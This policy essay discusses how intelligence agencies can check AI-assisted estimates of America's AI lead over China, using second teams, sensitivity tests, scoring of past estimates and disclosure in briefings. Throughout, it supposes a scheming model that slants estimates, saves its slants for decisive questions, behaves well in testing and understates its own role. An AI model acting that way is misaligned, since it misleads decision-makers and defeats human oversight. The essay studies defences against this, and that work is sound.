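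The government is pushing agencies to adopt AI faster. In March 2026 the intelligence director's office was developing a framework to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). An agency could probably still restrict models on a handful of questions without breaking any published rule. Trump told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to deployment, and an agency's head could reasonably defend these restrictions as necessary.

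### The cost of being slower

Restricting AI will slow analysts down on a subject where speed may matter more than on any other. Companies release new models every few weeks, and an estimate that arrives after the decision is useless even if it is unbiased. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change American intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete before they realize it. Directive 203 also requires analysis to be timely and to draw on all relevant information, and people working unaided will miss documents that a model would have found. If the model is honest, as it probably is, the agency accepts these delays and omissions for little benefit.

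How much time an agency loses depends on which tasks it restricts. Suppose four analysts can each spend 35 hours a week on the estimate in the earlier example. They would need about two and a half weeks with no model, six or seven working days with narrow tools, and five or six working days with a general model whose work they redid. If the decision were due in two weeks, a complete ban would make the estimate late. Narrow tools would let the analysts finish about three days early, and a general model would save only one more day.

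Under the plan for the lead estimate, most of the tasks closed to models involve little text. A slant in the key judgements or the descriptions of the main sources could do great harm, but people can write these fairly quickly. Searching and translating involve the most reading, and the plan allows tools for both. An agency can also make up for lost time by adding people. Eight analysts with no model would finish about as fast as four with narrow tools, though it might be hard to find eight who read Chinese and understand machine learning.

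In an emergency, even a few days may be too long to wait. If a Chinese laboratory suddenly released a model that seemed to leap ahead, the agency could use a general model to produce a quick estimate, label it clearly, and later replace it with one done by people. ODNI's Directive 206 already allows something similar. In a crisis, an agency can send out a report without its sources if it reissues the report with them within 30 days. Officials should wait for the replacement estimate before taking any step that would be hard to reverse.

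Working faster can do harm as well. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital systems which reward speed gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Edmondson doesn't measure this effect, but the argument fits the Ames case, where the Pentagon was pressing for speed. War on the Rocks notes that too much automation can also erode a workforce's critical thinking. If analysts could no longer estimate the lead without a model, an agency that came to distrust its models would have no alternative.

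The objection will probably get stronger. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and a rival's newest methods may become too complicated for a human analyst to follow in the time available. If an agency still banned models then, its estimates would be honest, but the analysts writing them wouldn't understand the evidence. The agency might have to let general models do the technical work and have its analysts check the claims they could still test, for example by running the rival's code to see whether it performs as the model predicted.

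## Checking a finished estimate and reporting it to decision-makers

Restrictions on models will sometimes fail, so an agency still has to check the finished estimate. It can test which inputs most affect the conclusion, score past estimates for errors that lean one way, and have a second team redo the work. The second team's work should come first, because the team has to start before anyone shows it the draft.

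### A second team that starts again

The second team gets the question and access to the original documents, including those the first team's software ranked low. It doesn't get the draft or any summary written by a model. It runs its own searches, uses tools from a different developer if it uses AI, and writes down its answer before seeing the first team's.

People who have already seen an answer are poor at checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Doing this research made people more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In a separate study with 192 people, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. The participants lacked expertise in the subjects and GPT-4 is old, so the size of the effect may differ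 for analysts. It is still safest to withhold the draft from the analysts checking it.

A second team is also the best way to find what a draft leaves out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all deletions. Using several AI reviewers therefore looks worthwhile for catching mistakes on the page, although Litvak didn't measure their false alarms. But only a team that searches the whole collection is likely to find a missing report.

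If one team puts America's lead at five months and the other at eight, averaging them to six and a half would hide the disagreement, which is the most useful information. The teams should compare their inputs until they know what caused the three-month difference. Perhaps the first team dropped a test because an AI model had labeled it unrepresentative. That would be worth investigating whether or not the model was scheming. If the teams still disagree, they should give officials both numbers.

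### Finding the inputs that drive the conclusion

Reviewers can't check everything, so they need to know which inputs could change a decision. Suppose, as before, that officials will loosen oversight of AI companies if the lead falls below four months. The real lead is the gap between released models, plus the American delay before release, minus the Chinese delay. With the invented figures below, the central estimate is 7 + 3 − 2 = 8 months. The last column shows the result of changing one input at a time.

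| Input | Central value (months) | Plausible range | Resulting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between released models | 7 | 5–8 | 6–9 |
| American delay before release | 3 | 1–5 | 6–10 |
| Chinese delay before release | 2 | 0–8 | 2–10 |

Only the Chinese delay could by itself reduce the lead to less than four months, and it would have to exceed six months to do so. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the evidence for that delay and on how that evidence reached the file.

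Changing one input at a time would miss a slant spread across several. If a model subtracted a month and a half from each of the first two inputs and added the same amount to the third, the lead would drop from eight months to three and a half, although every input stayed within its range. Reviewers should also change all the inputs that one model handled at once, so that each change pushes the lead in the same direction, then repeat the calculation without the documents that the model selected.

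Knowing which figures matter makes spot checks more useful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes tests in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. The reviewer fixed the error in all 20 cases where it looked up the source line that exposed it. But when allowed only one lookup, it caught a third of the errors, because it usually looked up the wrong line. The tests covered only wrong figures, not misleading choices of evidence.

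### Scoring past estimates

An agency can also compare its old estimates with what it later learned. A consistent slant would move the average error away from zero.

Suppose honest errors have a standard deviation of three months. The average of n independent errors then has a standard deviation of 3/√n. A test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, looking in one direction, does so when the average exceeds 1.645 × 3/√n. To catch a real slant of s months 80 per cent of the time, the slant has to exceed that line by another 0.842 × 3/√n. Solving for n gives:

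n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 3 / s)²

n is about 56 for a one-month slant and about 14 for a two-month slant. The table assumes that the agency makes four estimates a year that it can later score, which is probably generous.

| Slant | Estimates needed | Time at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month, every time | 56 | 14 years |
| Two months, every time | 14 | 3.5 years |
| Two months, every time, but the agency doesn't know which direction to look in | 18 | 4.5 years |
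| Two months, in one estimate out of four | About 225 | 56 years |

The last row is the most worrying, because a careful schemer would save its slants for estimates that were close to changing a decision. The agency also can't score an estimate until the truth emerges, which may take years for unreleased models, so scoring alone is too slow to protect a decision about AI.

Soviet missiles provide a real case of errors that leaned one way. After the missile gap, American agencies overcorrected. In CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff shows that every yearly estimate from 1963 to 1968 projected too few long-range missiles. These are four of the projections:

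| Year of estimate | Soviet ICBMs projected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

If the errors had been independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of six low estimates in a row would have been 1 in 64. In fact, the estimators kept assuming that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, so they were largely repeating one honest mistake. A bad score is a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

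Nobody could fully score the 1963 projection until 1969, by which time the agencies had issued five more projections that were too low. Scoring their figures for the next year or two would have been faster, but those figures were often accurate, so the results would have been falsely reassuring.

A second team can shorten the wait, because the agency can compare two estimates without knowing the true answer. Suppose the three-month standard deviation comes from two independent sources: 2.4 months from things neither team can know and 1.8 months from each team's own choices. (Independent errors combine as squares, and 2.4² + 1.8² = 3².) Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the shared unknowns and leaves a difference with a standard deviation of about 2.5 months. The agency would then need about ten pairs to detect a two-month slant in one team's work. That isn't many fewer than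 14, but a second team could redo ten old estimates in a few months. It should see only the documents that existed at the time and avoid the first team's models, since a slant common to both teams would cancel out too.

### How Team B added a slant of its own

The low missile estimates helped lead to the best-known American experiment with a second team. By 1975, members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the agencies were underestimating Soviet weapons. The board's chairman asked President Ford for a competing analysis. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

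Three outside panels, together called Team B, received the same data as the government's analysts. Two studied missile accuracy and air defences. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives. According to the third panel's report, reprinted in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), its mandate was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimate indicated. The mandate did not include testing whether those aims were less ambitious.

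The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) judged the two technical panels useful. It found that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of the panel on Soviet objectives. The advisory board that had complained about the estimates helped pick the people who would reassess them. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious outsiders, and garbled, one-sided details leaked to the press.

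Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the objectives panel's criticisms were wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared, overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles, and described an intense military build-up just after Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet way to detect submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

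Two senators on the committee defended the exercise. Daniel Moynihan argued that sceptics were a sensible choice for learning why earlier estimates had gone wrong, just as a review in 1962 might have chosen people who had doubted the missile gap. His argument supports using sceptics to criticise an estimate, but not to produce its replacement. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right. If Garthoff is correct, the panel did badly by Wallop's standard.

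Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, though Garthoff thinks it made some CIA statements on Soviet aims more equivocal. An agency worried that its AI models understate China's progress could easily repeat the mistake by asking a second team to argue that the lead is shorter. It should instead ask that team how long the lead is, and choose members who disagree with each other. If it also wants the strongest case for one side, it should commission the same for the other.

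### When people defer to AI

Human review offers little protection if the reviewers accept whatever a model tells them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people do this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including America, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

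After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right. Reviewers who couldn't have written an estimate themselves may therefore be the most likely to defer. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures under time pressure, which is very different from reading a report on Chinese AI.

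*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Training may explain the gap, although the comparison group took the survey three years earlier, when AI was less familiar.

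The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is sensible with ordinary software, but a scheming model might earn the same description by behaving well in its tests.

Some soldiers trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations reduced their distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a scheming AI adviser would also write the explanations, and could slant them too.

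Doctors have shown the opposite tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

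Checking a model's work on an estimate is probably more like reading mammograms than approving an air strike, because most of it is routine and the model is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An agency can reduce that work by putting the source passage beside each claim.

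There is much less evidence on experts who review AI-written analysis. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists started from an AI draft and added most of the final report's content. Afterwards, 31 per cent agreed that anchoring on the draft was a concern and 23 per cent disagreed, but people are poor judges of their own anchoring. One randomised study, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), recruited 32 intelligence analysts, but it tested whether they could spot AI-generated images. A review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), found no paper that tested whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions.

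An agency could fill part of this gap by planting slants in practice drafts, as Litvak planted errors in papers. Some drafts should contain a misleading emphasis and others should omit an important report. If reviewers caught 6 of 20 slants, their true detection rate would probably lie between 12 and 54 per cent. Even this wide range would be better than the invented detection rates in the leverage scores.

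### What a briefing should disclose

The agencies have not settled how to report AI's part in an estimate. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief. Pfaff recommends separating AI contributions from human ones, describing the prompts, and keeping logs so that investigators can later work out whether a model contributed to a mistake. Prompts and logs belong in the file, since a president has no time for them. A briefing could cover the essentials in a short paragraph, such as this invented one:

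> China's best models likely trail America's by six to nine months. We have moderate confidence in this estimate. It depends mainly on how long China holds back its best models, and we have only one human source on that. Two of our five machine-learning specialists believe the source and put America's lead below four months. A language model translated the Chinese documents, and an analyst checked the passages we relied on. No model chose the tests or drafted this judgement. An AI company that wants looser rules supplied a third of the test results, and a government laboratory has rerun those tests.

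The paragraph lists the tasks the model performed, because a bare "produced with AI assistance" would soon appear on every report and readers would ignore it. It gives the dissenters' expertise and their reason for disagreeing, neither of which readers of the public estimate on Iraq's aluminium tubes ever learned. It also states that the company had an interest in the answer and what the agency did about it.

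If the estimate has changed since the last briefing, the briefer should say whether the cause was new evidence, a new method or a new model. The 1978 committee likewise wanted estimates to highlight significant changes from earlier ones. A person should write this explanation from the agency's records, since a scheming model could understate its own role in the change.

Even if a report discloses the use of AI, officials won't know which way a model might have slanted the result. A description of what people checked is therefore more useful than a general warning about AI.

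### One official with two jobs

Jay Clayton oversees the agencies that estimate America's lead and also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. There is no public evidence that he has pressed analysts for a particular answer, but anyone in both jobs has a stake in the estimate. The Force's chairman can use a short lead to argue for more money and power, or cite a long one as a sign that the Force is succeeding. Analysts may anticipate what their director wants without being told, and a reward-seeking model might too.

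Combining the roles does help in one way, because Clayton can tell analysts exactly which decisions are coming. The 1978 committee wanted estimates to serve policymakers' needs better, but it wrote that they "must define the questions, not the answers".

The Force could follow that rule by setting the question and letting another senior official, who has no role in the Force, approve the estimate. That official should also choose the second team, to avoid the mistake made with Team B. Dissenting analysts need a way to reach the president and Congress's intelligence committees without going through Clayton. The estimate still wouldn't be fully independent, because the director would control budgets and careers. Appointing someone else to chair the Force would be a cleaner solution.

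### Policies that don't hang on one number

Officials can also make a slant less valuable by changing how they use the estimate. Suppose a rule requires 14 weeks of safety testing but drops the tests entirely if the estimated lead falls below four months. As in the earlier leverage example, the true lead is seven months and honest estimates have a standard deviation of two months. A slant that lowers the estimate by two months raises the chance of dropping the tests from 7 to 31 per cent, which reduces testing by an average of 3.4 weeks.

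A graded rule could instead require two weeks of testing for each month of lead. The same slant would then cut testing from 14 weeks to 10 every time. The average loss would be slightly larger, but nobody would skip testing altogether. The graded rule is better if the first few weeks of testing catch the worst problems, which seems likely.

Officials could also refuse to drop the tests unless two separate estimates both put the lead below four months. If the second estimate is honest and its errors are independent of the first's, a two-month slant in the first would lead to the wrong decision about 2 per cent of the time instead of 31 per cent. Errors common to both estimates would weaken this protection. The rule would also slow action when the lead really is short. With a true lead of three months, one honest estimate would fall below the threshold 69 per cent of the time, but two would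 both do so only 48 per cent of the time.

For larger decisions, officials can ask whether they would still choose a policy if the lead were two, seven or twelve months. Better security against theft at American laboratories is useful at any of those leads. Abolishing safety tests makes sense, if at all, only when the lead is very short, so officials should require much stronger evidence before doing it. They could also make any loosening of the rules expire after 90 days unless a second team confirms the estimate behind it. An attack on a Chinese data centre can't be undone, so they should have the second team's answer before ordering one.
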